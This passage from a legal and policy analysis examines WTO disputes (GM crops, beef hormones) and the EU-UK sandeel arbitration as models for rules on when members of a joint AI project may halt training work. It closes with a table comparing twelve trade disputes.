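The EC had also relied on the Appellate Body's statement in the hormone case that a government may follow a respected minority of scientists. The panel said this applied only to divergent views set out in the same risk assessment, and that it knew of no such views in the assessments of T25. It added that its experts had not described the risks of the GM products as life-threatening or as a clear and imminent danger.

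Critics of the panel reply that neither the treaty nor the hormone ruling contains such a condition. Scientists often make progress by finding faults in earlier work, and a good criticism has value even without a complete rival assessment. Researchers may also discover that the evidence is too thin only when they try to assess the risk, and under the panel's approach that attempt could itself rule out a provisional measure. GM crops were also hard to test, because laboratory tests could not reliably predict some of their effects in the field and large field trials might cause the harm that regulators feared. Herwig concludes that the panel's understanding of risk does not suit new technologies about which little is known.

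This criticism is largely right, and it would apply strongly to AI. Sceptics of a favourable safety assessment often argue that the tests would have missed any danger, without claiming to know that the model is dangerous. The panel's approach gives that argument almost no weight. In the second hormone dispute, in 2008, the Appellate Body gave more room to new evidence that casts doubt on an earlier assessment.

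But the panel was reasonably concerned that assessments would become a formality if Austria could ignore favourable ones. The EC had also failed to identify any uncertainties in its committees' work or to explain why they would justify a ban. A member of an AI project would have a better case than Austria did if it named a specific flaw in the tests and showed how that flaw could hide a specific danger.

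Other commentators defended the ruling as narrower than its critics feared. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* argues that countries could still adopt strict laws on GM organisms and reject applications, and that the panel faulted the EC only for not applying its own rules properly. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that the EU kept its right to assess risks before approving seeds. The panel did not decide whether GM products were safe.

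The EC was therefore free to refuse approval and give reasons, but a refusal on health grounds would have been an SPS measure and would have needed scientific support. Where the EC's committees had already found a product safe, a refusal would probably have failed for the same reason as the national bans. A refusal would have been easier to defend where an assessment had found a danger, or where an adequate assessment was not yet possible.

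A state may also have reasons unrelated to health. The panel thought that one requirement could count as two measures if it had two independent purposes. The part that served an ethical purpose, for example, would fall under other WTO agreements, which do not require a risk assessment. If a halt clause copied this approach, a member with weak safety evidence would be tempted to describe its objection as ethical.

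The EC also wanted the WTO panel to consider the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on GM organisms that endorses precaution. The panel replied that it had to consider other treaties only if they bound every WTO member, and the three complainants were not parties to the protocol. It could use other treaties, like a dictionary, to help establish what a word means, but saw no need to. If only some members of an AI project joined a separate safety treaty, they could not rely on that treaty to change how a tribunal read the project's rules.

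### How Europe responded

The panel published its 1,087-page report on 29 September 2006, more than three years after the WTO had set it up and far beyond the usual six months. The parties had repeatedly asked for more time, and the panel had needed to find scientific experts.

By then the EC had begun approving GM products again. According to an account reprinted in Ecolomics International's *EC-Biotech Analyses*, the panel made no recommendation about the moratorium in its draft report because the moratorium had ended in the form the complainants had challenged. In its final report, the panel told the EC to comply to the extent that the moratorium had "not already ceased to exist". The US insisted that politically motivated delays continued.

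The EC did not appeal, and the WTO adopted the report on 21 November 2006. Less than a month later, a large majority of EU member states voted to let Austria keep its bans on two GM maize varieties. In a WTO (2010) news item, the EU counted 34 authorisations since the panel began, while the US complained that there had been none since August of that year.

*Unspoken SPS-Plus and SPS-Minus Aspirations* (2021) describes the later system as open to GM products in theory but difficult in practice. The EU settled with Canada and Argentina, while the US continued to complain but did not litigate again. Member states could also opt out of growing a crop the Commission had authorised if they gave reasons other than health or the environment, and most had done so.

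### Withholding consent in a joint AI project

Members of a joint AI project could stop work in the same way. Under MacAskill's design, six of the nine founders must agree on which company does the work and on the responsible scaling policy. Any four could hold up either decision by withholding their agreement, without ordering a halt or using a kill switch. If the policy required a similar vote before each larger training run, they could hold up each of those runs too.

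A clause that covered only formal halts would miss a halt caused by not deciding. The *EC–Biotech* panel could recognise an undeclared moratorium partly because it had four years of history and many stalled applications to examine. An AI project might have only one decision pending, and a few weeks without an answer could be either obstruction or careful thought. Examining whether the delay was justified, as the panel did, might take longer than the delay. A fixed deadline for each decision would be cruder but easier to enforce. A member that named a test it was waiting for could receive a short extension.

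Responsibility would also be hard to assign in a joint project. The EC answered at the WTO for everything its member states and institutions had done, so the panel did not need to decide how much each had contributed. In a joint project, each of the four founders could say its own vote had not stopped anything, and one that abstained could say it had taken no position. Each founder would therefore have to give its own reasons by the deadline.

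Under the panel's reasoning, the rule against undue delay would limit a member's reasons for postponing a decision, but it would not oblige the member to approve the work. A member waiting for a better safety standard would have to propose it as a condition of going ahead. A member that thought the evidence insufficient would have to refuse provisionally and help obtain more. Either answer would give the other members a position they could test against the evidence.

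## The second hormone ruling: reopening settled science and how closely to review it

In the GM crops dispute, the panel treated a favourable safety assessment as almost enough by itself to rule out a provisional ban. The Appellate Body gave governments more freedom two years later, in its 2008 ruling on a second beef hormones dispute. The ruling makes it easier to reopen a question that scientists had apparently settled, and limits how far a tribunal may second-guess a government's science.

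### A new directive and a complaint in reverse

After losing the first case in 1998, the EC started 17 studies of the six hormones and asked the United States, Canada and other countries for data. The European Union's *Directive 2003/74/EC* (2003) then split the old ban in two. The EC's scientific committee had concluded that oestradiol-17β both starts tumours and helps them grow, so the directive permanently banned it as a growth promoter and ended most of its veterinary uses. The committee thought too little was known about the other five hormones to quantify the risk, so the directive banned those provisionally.

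To match Article 5.7, the directive required the European Commission to seek more information on the five hormones and to review the bans regularly. It set no deadline for this, although it gave the Commission two years to report on alternatives to oestradiol for treating sick cattle.

The EC notified the WTO of the change in November 2003 and argued that the retaliation should end. The United States and Canada kept their duties. The office of the US Trade Representative's case page, *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, dates the EC's complaint to 8 November 2004. In the office's *Oral Statement of the United States at the First Meeting* (2005), American lawyers told the panel that the EC had made no effort to show it had met the conditions for ending the retaliation.

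The state with the ban was therefore the complainant this time, which confused the panel about who had to prove what. The panel presumed that both sides had acted in good faith, then decided that the two presumptions cancelled out. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this approach in *United States* (2008), its report of 16 October. The EC had to describe its new measure clearly and explain how it corrected the faults found in 1998. For the provisional bans, this included identifying the gaps in the evidence. A member of a joint AI project that lost a dispute and then imposed a revised halt could reasonably have the same duty.

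### What a panel may judge

In March 2008 the panel had ruled against both the permanent ban and the provisional ones. On the permanent ban, its main mistake was to ask which scientists were right. The WTO Appellate Body held that the state carries out the risk assessment and the panel only reviews it. The question is whether respectable evidence and coherent reasoning support the assessment, even if most scientists would disagree with it. A panel should take four steps:

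1. Identify the scientific basis for the measure, which may be a minority view.
2. Check that this basis comes from a qualified and respected source, and that the work is rigorous enough to count as legitimate science in its field.
3. Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence gives enough support to the particular conclusions the state drew from it.
4. Decide whether those conclusions "sufficiently warrant" the measure.

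The same limits apply to the panel's expert advisers. They can help with each step, but the panel should not ask whether they would have done the assessment the same way or reached the same result.

This is still stricter than the test the EC wanted, which any reasonable scientific basis would satisfy. A state can fail at the third step by drawing a strong conclusion from a sound but weak study, as Japan did with its experiments on apples.

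The panel had worked in the opposite order, first summarising its six experts' views at length and then following the majority or the opinion it found best argued. The main scientific issue was whether oestradiol-17β is genotoxic, meaning that it damages DNA. The EC's committee believed that it was, so no dose could be called safe. Dr Boobis told the panel there was no good evidence that the hormone damages DNA in living animals. Dr Guttenplan pointed to a study in which a product of the hormone had caused mutations in the skin of mice. Dr Cogliano said that the two sides were interpreting the same evidence with different assumptions, the EC that there was no safe threshold and the United States and Canada that there was one, and that nobody had demonstrated either.

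Under the Appellate Body's test, the panel should have started with the studies the EC cited, which the panel did not mention in its analysis. It should then have considered whether testimony such as Cogliano's and Guttenplan's showed that the EC's position had respectable support.

Three of the experts, including Guttenplan, had also agreed that the cancer risk from residues in meat was not appreciable. The Appellate Body replied that deciding this was not the task of the panel or the experts. This follows from the state's right to choose zero risk, but it is striking, since the agreement of three specialists is surely relevant to whether a ban makes sense. It means a ban can survive even when the tribunal's own experts think the danger is tiny.

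The EC also filled a gap from the first case, in which it had no proper study of what happens if farmers misuse the hormones. Its committee now cited experiments in which misplaced implants and wrong doses raised residues of oestradiol and related substances to between two and several hundred times the level in untreated meat. The panel had set this evidence aside, and the Appellate Body held that the panel should have considered it.

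The EC still had to assess specifically the danger from residues in treated meat, but it did not have to separate their effect from that of hormones people take in from other sources. It only had to show that the residues could contribute to harm. The same rule would help a member that halted AI work because a model might assist someone making a weapon. The member would have to show that the model could contribute to the danger, but not how much of the danger came from the model rather than from textbooks or other software.

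### When settled evidence becomes insufficient again

The provisional bans were hard to justify because JECFA, the United Nations agencies' expert committee, had already assessed all five hormones. Both sides accepted that evidence that was once sufficient can later become insufficient. The United States gave the example of a new pathway by which a danger could reach people. Canada mentioned new harmful effects, effects at lower doses and new sources of exposure.

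The panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question the "fundamental precepts" of earlier knowledge before settled science could be reopened. The EC objected that one good study might be enough. The WTO Appellate Body said the panel was in effect demanding a paradigm shift, a change so radical that scientists come to see the whole subject differently. Such changes are rare, and a government that had to wait for one could hardly ever use Article 5.7.

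To reopen settled science, new evidence must come from a qualified and respected source and must call into question whether the existing body of evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk. It need not prove the earlier conclusion wrong or provide enough material for a new assessment. But small advances at the margins of a subject are not enough, and neither is the possibility of more research, which always exists.

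A dispute about children's hormones showed how the test might work. In 1994 Klein and colleagues published a method of measuring oestradiol that was about 100 times more sensitive than the usual one. Their measurements suggested that children produce much less of the hormone before puberty than scientists had thought. If so, the amount they take in from treated beef is larger relative to what their bodies make, and could matter more.

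Dr Sippell, one of the panel's experts, called the new methods a "quantum leap" and thought the available data insufficient. Dr De Brabander said he could not call JECFA's older data bad, but nobody would know whether they were good until someone checked them with modern methods. Even Boobis, who thought the new method had not been properly validated, accepted that boys' levels were lower than scientists had believed, though not as low as Klein and colleagues had reported.

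The panel was unconvinced, partly because the study concerned oestradiol and the provisional bans covered the other five hormones. The objection was reasonable, but the EC's committee had based its conclusions on all six hormones partly on uncertainty about the body's own hormone production. The Appellate Body said the panel should have looked further into the connection between oestradiol and the other five. It did not decide that the study made the evidence insufficient.

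AI evaluators could easily face a similar situation. Suppose a project's safety team finds that a model cannot carry out a dangerous task, and outside researchers then publish a better way of drawing out what models can do. If the new method reveals abilities in similar models that the old tests missed, it casts doubt on the team's result without showing that this model is dangerous. Under the GM crops panel's approach, the completed assessment would probably have prevented a provisional halt. Under the 2008 ruling, a member could call a halt while someone repeated the tests, but a general suspicion that the tests had missed something would still not be enough.

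The Appellate Body also said that a state acting provisionally must be able to show some evidence that a risk may exist and a rational link between that evidence and the measure. The state should be able to say what information is missing and how it plans to get it. In an emergency, a tribunal should judge these efforts in light of the urgency. The Appellate Body called the insufficiency of evidence "transitory", lasting only until the government obtains what it needs for a more objective assessment. The EC promised regular review but set no deadline, which fits this description rather loosely.

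### International standards and stricter goals

International standards based on JECFA's work already existed for four of the five provisionally banned hormones, and a standard for the fifth, MGA, was in preparation. The panel reasoned that because a measure that follows an international standard is presumed lawful, the assessment behind the standard must be adequate and based on sufficient evidence. It judged the EC's claims against JECFA's assessments.

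The Appellate Body agreed that these assessments were relevant evidence but held that they were not conclusive. The presumption in Article 3.2 benefits states that follow a standard, and a tribunal may not turn it into an extra burden on states that choose more protection. Article 5.7 also allows a state to base a provisional measure on information from international organisations, so the existence of that information cannot rule out such a measure. The evidence behind a standard may also have become outdated.

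A government's wish for more protection can affect the scope and methods of its risk assessment, but it cannot decide the result. The Appellate Body considered the panel too rigid in holding, as the GM crops panel had, that a government's goals have nothing to do with whether evidence is sufficient. A government that wants to avoid even small risks to children, for example, may need research that the international body never did. Its assessment must still be rigorous and objective. In a joint AI project, a cautious member could therefore ask for tests of rarer or more extreme failures than the safety team had examined, but could not declare the evidence insufficient simply because it was cautious.

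### Two experts who had worked on the disputed assessments

The WTO Appellate Body also found that the panel had treated the EC unfairly by appointing Boobis and Boisseau as experts. Both had served on JECFA, Boisseau when it assessed all six hormones and Boobis when it assessed four of them. Boisseau chaired the 1999 session on the three natural hormones, and Boobis was one of its two rapporteurs. The EC argued that JECFA's work was outdated and inadequate, so the panel was asking the two experts to evaluate criticism of their own conclusions. The panel had thought their JECFA experience would make them more useful.

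The test is whether there are objective grounds for "justifiable doubts" about an expert's independence, and the EC's other objections did not meet it. Boobis had received money from drug companies, but the EC had no evidence linking him to makers of hormones or other veterinary drugs. Boisseau had told the French Senate in 1996 that the natural hormones were safe, but he was talking about medical treatment of animals. The Appellate Body expected experts to hold strong views on their subject and did not object to these two for doing so.

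The ruling makes good experts harder to find. Only six available candidates had extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one party had objected to each of them. Canada warned that excluding JECFA's members would make the choice even harder. But a panel can still ask JECFA to explain its work and leave other experts to judge it, because Article 11.2 allows panels to consult international organisations.

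That division would suit an AI project, where the people who designed the safety tests may be the only ones who fully understand them. They could explain the tests to a tribunal but should not advise it on whether the tests were good enough. Past funding from an AI company would not automatically exclude an expert, but funding from the contractor whose model was in dispute probably should.

### Whether this deference is workable

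Governments disagreed during the appeal about how much a panel should defer. Australia, a third party, argued for "considerable deference" but not total deference, which is close to what the Appellate Body decided. New Zealand thought the panel had acted properly by relying on eminent experts. The United States and Canada saw choosing between experts as part of finding the facts.

The hardest part of the new test is the third step. A panel needs its experts to tell it whether a study supports a conclusion, and an expert who thinks the conclusion is wrong may find it hard to say that the evidence adequately supports it. Scientists do something similar when they review each other's papers, so the task isn't impossible. But a panel could use Guttenplan's evidence either to uphold the ban or to strike it down. He said that the EC had thoroughly identified possible harms and that the potential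 for harm seemed reasonable, but that the evidence on whether the harm would occur was weak.

The 2008 standard partly answers Peel's earlier criticism that WTO tribunals rely too much on science because they lack shared values to draw on. If Cogliano was right that the two sides had only chosen different assumptions, the Appellate Body's test would leave that choice largely to the government. But Peel's explanation also suggests why panels will find the test hard to follow. The panel in this case cited the correct principles from 1998, including the right to rely on minority views, and still decided which science it preferred. A panel can more easily defend a ruling by citing what most experts said than by explaining why a minority view was respectable enough.

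Deference also makes pretexts harder to catch, since a rich government can pay for many competent studies and cite whichever one suits it. *Continued suspense* (2010) uses the ruling to compare the duty to assess risks with GATT's older rule that states must treat imports no worse than domestic goods. If tribunals review the science lightly, they have to rely more on rules against unequal treatment to expose protectionism. The same would apply to a joint AI project, where a member could probably find a respected researcher to support almost any halt.

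### No ruling on the bans, and a deal over beef

The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against both the permanent and the provisional bans. It did not decide whether either ban was lawful because, it said, the panel's analysis had too many flaws and the facts were too contested for it to complete the analysis itself. The 1998 ruling remained in effect and the retaliation could continue. The Appellate Body recommended that the two sides start new proceedings without delay to find out whether the EC had complied.

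Instead, they made a deal in a memorandum of May 2009. Europe kept its ban but opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle raised without growth hormones, at first 20,000 tonnes a year and later 45,000. The United States reduced its duties and ended the last of them in 2011, the same year Canada reached a similar settlement. The Congressional Research Service reported that the ban was still in force in January 2017.

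Exporters in other countries, including Australia and Uruguay, could also use the quota and took a growing share of it. In December 2016 the United States began to consider restoring its duties. A further agreement in 2019 reserved 35,000 of the quota's 45,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years.

The settlement worked because American ranchers could raise some cattle without hormones and sell that beef to Europe, so nobody had to agree about the science. Members of a joint AI project could make a similar bargain if they still had useful work that avoided the disputed danger, such as improving an existing model while a larger training run stayed on hold. If the halt covered the project's only important training run, they would have much less to trade.

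## The North Sea sandeel closure: a halt on a shared resource reviewed in 2025

The EU spent more than a decade defending its beef ban against the United States and Canada. In 2024 it challenged a British ban on fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds, seals and larger fish eat. It brought the case under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA), the treaty that has governed trade and fishing between the EU and the UK since Brexit, rather than at the WTO. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025) calls the result the first ruling under the TCA. The arbitrators still used a test that the WTO's Appellate Body had set out in the dispute over Japan's fruit varieties, asking whether there was a "rational or objective relationship" between the ban and the science.

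In the sandeel case, two parties had agreed to share a resource, and one of them stopped the fishing for both. In this respect the case resembles a joint AI project more than any of the WTO disputes does, since those were about states keeping out other states' goods.

### A ban that cost one side almost everything

Under the TCA, the EU and the UK set catch limits for shared fish stocks and divide them by fixed percentages. In 2024 the EU held about 97% of the North Sea sandeel quota. Each side may decide on conservation measures in its own waters, but during an adjustment period from 1 January 2021 to 30 June 2026, each had to give the other's vessels "full access" to fish the agreed stocks. On 26 March 2024, during that period, the UK closed the English waters of the North Sea to sandeel fishing and the Scottish Government closed all Scottish waters.

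British officials estimated that the English closure would cost EU vessels £41.2 million a year in revenue. That figure overstates the vessels' lost profit, but it leaves out losses at the Danish factories that turn sandeels into fishmeal and fish oil. British vessels lost almost nothing, because the government had not given them any of the UK's sandeel quota since 2021.

The EU argued that this was discrimination and asked why the UK had begun its conservation policy with a fish caught almost entirely by EU vessels. The tribunal dismissed the claim because the ban applied to all vessels, the unequal effect came from quota shares that both sides had agreed, and the UK had chosen sandeels for their place in the food web. The EU accepted that the purpose was conservation, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether the ban was a pretext.

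The ruling is therefore a poor guide to exposing a pretextual halt. The UK could show some sincerity because it had stopped its own boats three years before it stopped anyone else's, but it gave up little by doing so, since it held 3% of the quota. A member with no advanced AI company would also give up little by halting its own work first.

The EU requested consultations on 16 April 2024 and arbitration on 25 October. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025) records a three-day hearing in January 2025, an interim report in March and a unanimous ruling on 28 April. The dispute lasted about a year, much less time than the GM crops panel took.

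### What counts as the best available scientific advice

The TCA requires each side to base its fisheries measures on the "best available scientific advice", but does not require a risk assessment. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), the three arbitrators had to decide what each part of that phrase means.

The tribunal held that advice is scientific if it is objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous within a scientific discipline. Advice is transparent if others can scrutinise and corroborate it. Under the treaty, the advice should come mainly from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body that advises on fish stocks, but both sides agreed that national agencies could also provide it.

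"Best" means the best of the advice available. The UK first argued that "available" covered only advice that already existed when ministers made their decision, but the tribunal extended it to advice that a government could reasonably have obtained at the time. A government therefore cannot skip an easy study and then argue that nobody had done it, though it need not wait for perfect evidence before it acts. A joint AI project could apply the same rule to a member that halts without running a decisive test it had access to.

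The advice must provide a real foundation for the measure, meaning there must be a rational or objective relationship between the two. But the measure does not have to conform to the advice, and ministers may weigh other factors.

The UK also argued that the EU had to lose because it had produced no scientific evidence of its own, but the tribunal disagreed. A complainant can point to better advice or show that the advice behind the measure is so clearly flawed that it cannot be the best available. It does not have to build its own model. This would matter in an AI dispute because members who object to a halt may lack the access or computing power to repeat the halting member's tests.

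The tribunal said that it could not offer its own scientific advice or settle scientific controversies. In the second hormone dispute, the Appellate Body asked panels to show similar restraint.

### A forecast that was probably too high

The English closure relied on advice from three public bodies: Natural England, the marine science agency Cefas and the Joint Nature Conservation Committee. They had reviewed the scientific literature and run a computer model of the North Sea food web, built with software called Ecopath with Ecosim. Two scientists had developed the model over six years and published it in 2007. An ICES working group had approved a 2015 version as a quality-assured standard. The agencies updated that version with data up to 2020, and the tribunal accepted that the updated model was not the one ICES had approved.

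The agencies simulated the food web at different levels of sandeel depletion, from no fishing to much heavier fishing than at present. To find out which simulation matched a closure of UK waters, they used the average share of the North Sea catch that came from those waters between 2003 and 2020, which was 58%. On that basis, they predicted that a full closure would increase seabird biomass, the combined weight of all the seabirds, by 7% in around ten years.

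The EU objected that the 58% left out Norwegian catches, which made the total too small and the UK's share too large. It put the correct figure at 39%. The UK replied that there was no public information on where Norwegian vessels caught their sandeels. When it tried what it understood to be the EU's method, it got 41%. The tribunal could not tell how either side had reached its number. However, the agencies' results included a low scenario of 38%, in which the predicted increase in seabirds fell from 7% to 4%. The tribunal concluded that 7% was probably an overestimate.

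The EU had other criticisms of the model:

- It treated all sandeels alike, although kittiwakes (a kind of gull) feed their chicks on young sandeels that the fishery does not target.
- It contained separate groups for diving and surface-feeding seabirds, but the agencies added the results together and reported a single figure.
- It spread predators evenly across the North Sea, so it could not distinguish a closure beside a seabird colony from one far out at sea.
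- It assumed constant fishing pressure until 2100.

The tribunal found the second point hard to understand but noted that it did not change the total. On the first and third points, it was not satisfied that the UK could reasonably have obtained the data needed to rebuild the model. The EU had not developed the fourth point. None of the flaws, separately or together, disqualified the advice.

Evidence other than the model also supported the measure. The literature review, which the EU did not challenge, described sandeels as the most important forage fish in the North Sea and an especially important food for seabird chicks. ICES had explained in November 2023 that its catch advice could not account for the food that nesting seabirds need locally, and that national regulation would have to do so. Officials had also warned ministers that the forecast was uncertain. The Scottish Government had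 used a literature review with no modelling of its own, and the EU accepted that review as the best available advice.

The EU's better argument was that the evidence supported a ban only within the feeding range of kittiwakes with chicks, because other predators could find food elsewhere. The tribunal replied that the evidence also covered the resilience of the sandeel stock, marine mammals, and seabirds outside the breeding season. That reply is a fair answer to the claim that a wider ban would do no extra good, but it does not show how much extra good a wider ban would do. ICES had remarked that it would make sense to study how to target closures for the most benefit at the least cost.

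The TCA's scientific test is easier to pass than the WTO's because it does not require the comparison of possible measures that was missing in the salmon case. Forecasts of harm from an AI system are likely to resemble the seabird forecast, which was plausible about the direction of the effect but unreliable about its size. Under a halt clause with the TCA's test, a member could act on such a forecast even if it was nearly double what it should have been, provided that other evidence supported the same conclusion.

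### Precaution without a duty to find out more

The TCA defines the precautionary approach as one in which a lack of adequate scientific information does not justify postponing or failing to take conservation measures. The approach is one of nine principles that each side must take into account.

The UK and the EU disagreed about when precaution could justify a measure. The UK argued that it could do so even if the science behind the measure was inadequate, but conceded that a government could not rely on precaution in good faith after deciding not to seek readily available information. The EU argued that precaution should apply only where the best available advice leaves room for uncertainty, and not where a government could have obtained better advice.

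The tribunal agreed that the precautionary approach applies where information is uncertain or insufficient. It found that both closures were based on the best available advice, so it did not decide whether precaution could justify a measure that lacked that basis. Scottish officials had told ministers that any prediction of the benefits would be highly uncertain, and had relied on the precautionary approach to recommend the Scottish closure anyway. The tribunal treated this reliance on precaution as part of the objective link between the advice and the closure.

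Unlike Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, the TCA's definition includes no duty to seek more evidence or to review the measure. This may be acceptable for fish, since conservation closures are often meant to last for decades. In a joint AI project, it would allow a member to halt work on thin evidence without having to gather more.

### Why the English closure failed and the Scottish one did not

The TCA requires each side to "have regard to" the principle of applying proportionate measures. An EU negotiating draft of March 2020 would have required the measures themselves to be proportionate, but the final text does not. The UK concluded that ministers who had considered proportionality in good faith could adopt a measure that was not proportionate.

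The tribunal took a middle position, holding that the principle must inform the decision but does not determine it. Ministers have to weigh the likely benefits of a measure against its economic, social and other consequences and take the result into account. The benefits need not exceed the harm, partly because nobody can compare benefits to seabirds with lost fishing income on the same scale. But the further the harm exceeds the benefits, the more doubtful the measure becomes. The tribunal's task was to check that ministers had done this weighing and left out nothing important, not to redo the weighing itself.

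The main document for the English closure was a submission to ministers dated 14 September 2023. Officials described the expected benefits, the losses to the EU industry, and the chance that its vessels could catch other fish or find sandeels elsewhere. Their only statement about the EU's right to fish was that the closure would not contravene any access obligation. None of the decision documents mentioned the adjustment period.

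The tribunal treated the failure to consider the loss of a treaty right as separate from the underestimate of financial losses. Besides the lost income for fishing crews and factories, losing a treaty right makes it harder for both parties to rely on what they have agreed. The two sides had negotiated the adjustment period to provide stability, and the UK overrode it without discussing it. Officials also did not explain why the closure could not wait until July 2026. They quoted a conservation group's view that seabird populations urgently needed to be made more resilient, but did not analyse the urgency themselves. The tribunal held that these gaps compromised the whole weighing exercise.

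The tribunal found that ministers had not properly considered whether the English ban was disproportionate. Kluwer Arbitration Blog and the BBC's *Sandeel fishing ban to remain in place* both simplified this finding, reporting that the ban was disproportionate.

The Scottish papers did mention the adjustment period and the duty to give full access. They also said that bird flu had killed large numbers of some seabird species in 2022, which the tribunal accepted as a reason to act before the period ended. Scottish officials had compared a full closure with doing nothing, closing one management area, a seasonal closure, and a voluntary closure. They estimated that a full closure would lose EU vessels £3.1 million to £4.0 million a year and judged that this did not outweigh the expected environmental gains. The loss was less than a tenth of the English figure, although the tribunal did not give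 that as its reason.

The English and Scottish decisions were probably more alike than their different outcomes suggest. By the tribunal's account, the Scottish papers recognised the EU's rights in one place and the urgency in another, and the tribunal supplied much of the connection between them. The Scottish decision passed review largely because Scottish officials had written down considerations that English officials had left out.

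Even so, the duty to weigh a partner's rights would be a useful addition to rules modelled on the SPS Agreement. Article 5.6 does not require a state to weigh the extra safety against what others lose. Under a TCA-style duty, a member that halted work on a joint AI project would have to state what the agreement had promised the others, such as a share of computing time or access to the finished model, and explain why the work could not continue until the next agreed safety review.

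### The same closure with better reasons

Both sides of the dispute welcomed the ruling. The Scottish Government's *Rural Affairs Secretary welcomes sandeel arbitration ruling* (2025) confirmed that the Scottish ban would stay. Baird Maritime's *Europeche welcomes arbitration ruling on EU-UK Sandeel case* reported that Europêche, which represents the EU fishing industry, was pleased with the finding on proportionality. The European Commission said the UK had to comply immediately and report its measures within 30 days, according to the BBC. The UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* called the fault a "procedural error" and said the UK was not legally obliged to reopen English waters.

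Instead, ministers made the decision again, relying on advice dated 13 May (UK Government, 2025). This time officials discussed the EU's access rights and its interest in stability at length. They argued that the closure was urgent because environmental targets for seabirds and marine food webs were being missed, bird flu was still spreading, and climate change was likely to make sandeels scarcer. They also lowered the estimate of lost EU revenue to about £30 million a year in the worst case. The Danish government had earlier suggested £13 million.

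Officials considered three alternatives:

- They rejected a partial closure because it would protect less, push fishing into smaller areas and be hard to enforce.
- They rejected ending the closure because that would abandon its purpose.
- They rejected reopening the waters until July 2026 because the EU would gain only parts of two fishing seasons, while the delay would weaken the ecosystem further.

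They recommended keeping the full closure. On 25 June 2025 Defra, the British environment ministry, announced that the UK had completed a new decision-making process that took the tribunal's requirements into account, and had told the EU that it had complied. By then the closure had covered all of the 2024 sandeel season and most of the 2025 one.

### Whether a halt should survive on a second attempt

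The obvious case against a procedural test is that the EU won its claim about English waters and its vessels gained nothing. British officials knew which answer would keep the ban and which topics the tribunal expected them to cover. They advised that a new decision would comply because it addressed "the particular aspects identified as lacking". The UK had told the tribunal that ministers must consider proportionality with an open mind, but it is hard to believe that their minds were fully open in May 2025, when the ban was already in force and officials were warning that conservation groups might sue if it were relaxed.

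The new advice is least convincing on partial closure. Officials wrote that an area based on the feeding ranges of seabirds with chicks would probably be very similar to the full closure. They added that assessing a partial closure properly would take significant extra analysis, which they had not done and did not propose to do. A tribunal with a power like the one in Article 5.6 could have tested the officials' claim if the EU had proposed a specific area. In the arbitration the EU had not, and the tribunal found the alternative it suggested too vague to assess.

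But the second decision included new reasoning. Officials considered for the first time whether to reopen the fishery for the rest of the adjustment period, and they gave reasons for urgency that the EU could check against data on bird flu and seabird numbers. If those reasons were good, it would have been odd to reopen the waters because an earlier memo had omitted them. The argument is stronger for AI, where a tribunal that ordered a dangerous training run to restart because of a gap in a government's paperwork would be putting procedure ahead of safety.

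The test therefore works well when a member halts work in good faith but in a hurry, because the member can correct its reasoning while the halt stays in place and no one is exposed to the danger. It works less well against a pretext, because the member needs only competent drafting to pass and gains time while it redrafts. On balance, a joint AI project should have a duty to weigh the partners' rights, but only alongside a substantive test, such as whether a milder measure would work. The project could also require a member to give its reasons on the day of the halt. A member that explained the urgency only after losing a case would then have to explain why it had not mentioned it before.

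## What the disputes have in common: outcomes, delays and remedies

The UK lost the argument over English waters but kept the closure. Several governments that lost SPS disputes at the WTO also kept their measures, at least for some years. Respondents lose most of these cases, but the rulings come slowly and have little consequence for the losing state.

### Twelve disputes compared

Four more SPS rulings, made between 2015 and 2022, belong in the comparison:

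- India banned American poultry and other farm products because of bird flu. The United States complained on 6 March 2012, according to USTR's *Measures Concerning the Importation of Certain Agricultural Products from the United States*, and won on appeal in the WTO's *India* (2015).
- The United States kept out fresh beef from northern Argentina because of foot-and-mouth disease, and Argentina won before a panel in 2015.
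- Russia banned pork from the whole EU because of African swine fever, and separately from four EU countries, as a case summary by Alcover (2017) describes. The EU won in 2017.
- Costa Rica stopped importing Mexican avocados to keep out a disease of avocado trees. Mexico complained on 8 March 2017, according to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2022*, and won before a panel five years later.

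The years in the table run from the complaint to the last report on the original measure. The articles listed are the main ones on which the winner succeeded, and they are from the SPS Agreement except in the sandeel case.

| Dispute (state with the measure) | Measure | Complaint | Final ruling | Years | Who won, and on what | What happened to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon (Australia) | 1975 | Oct 1995 | Oct 1998 | 3.0 | Canada: 5.1, 5.5 | Lifted 1999; new rules partly unlawful; settled 2000 |
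| Hormones in beef (EC) | 1989 | Early 1996 | Jan 1998 | 2.0 | US, Canada: 5.1 | Kept, despite retaliation from 1999 |
| Fruit varieties (Japan) | 1987 | Apr 1997 | Feb 1999 | 1.9 | US: 2.2, 5.1 | Dropped at the end of 1999 |
| Apples (Japan) | 1990s | Mar 2002 | Nov 2003 | 1.7 | US: 2.2, 5.1 | Relaxed 2004; lost again and settled 2005 |
| GM crops (EC) | 1999 | May 2003 | Sept 2006 | 3.4 | US, Canada, Argentina: 8 (delays); 2.2, 5.1 (national bans) | Moratorium already over; some national bans kept |
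| Second hormone dispute (EC) | 2003 | Nov 2004 | Oct 2008 | 3.9 | Nobody: no ruling on the bans | Kept; beef quota agreed 2009 |
| Poultry (India) | 2011 | Mar 2012 | June 2015 | 3.2 | US: 2.2, 5.1 | Revised; settled 2023 |
| Beef (US) | 2001 | Aug 2012 | July 2015 | 2.9 | Argentina: 2.2, 5.1, 8 | Beef admitted from 2018 |
| Pork (Russia) | 2014 | Apr 2014 | Feb 2017 | 2.9 | EU: 2.2, 5.1 | Separate sanctions still kept pork out |
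| Fukushima food (Korea) | 2011–13 | May 2015 | Apr 2019 | 3.9 | Korea, except on transparency | Kept |
| Avocados (Costa Rica) | 2015 | Mar 2017 | Apr 2022 | 5.1 | Mexico: 2.2, 2.3, 5.1, 5.5 | Lifted 2022 |
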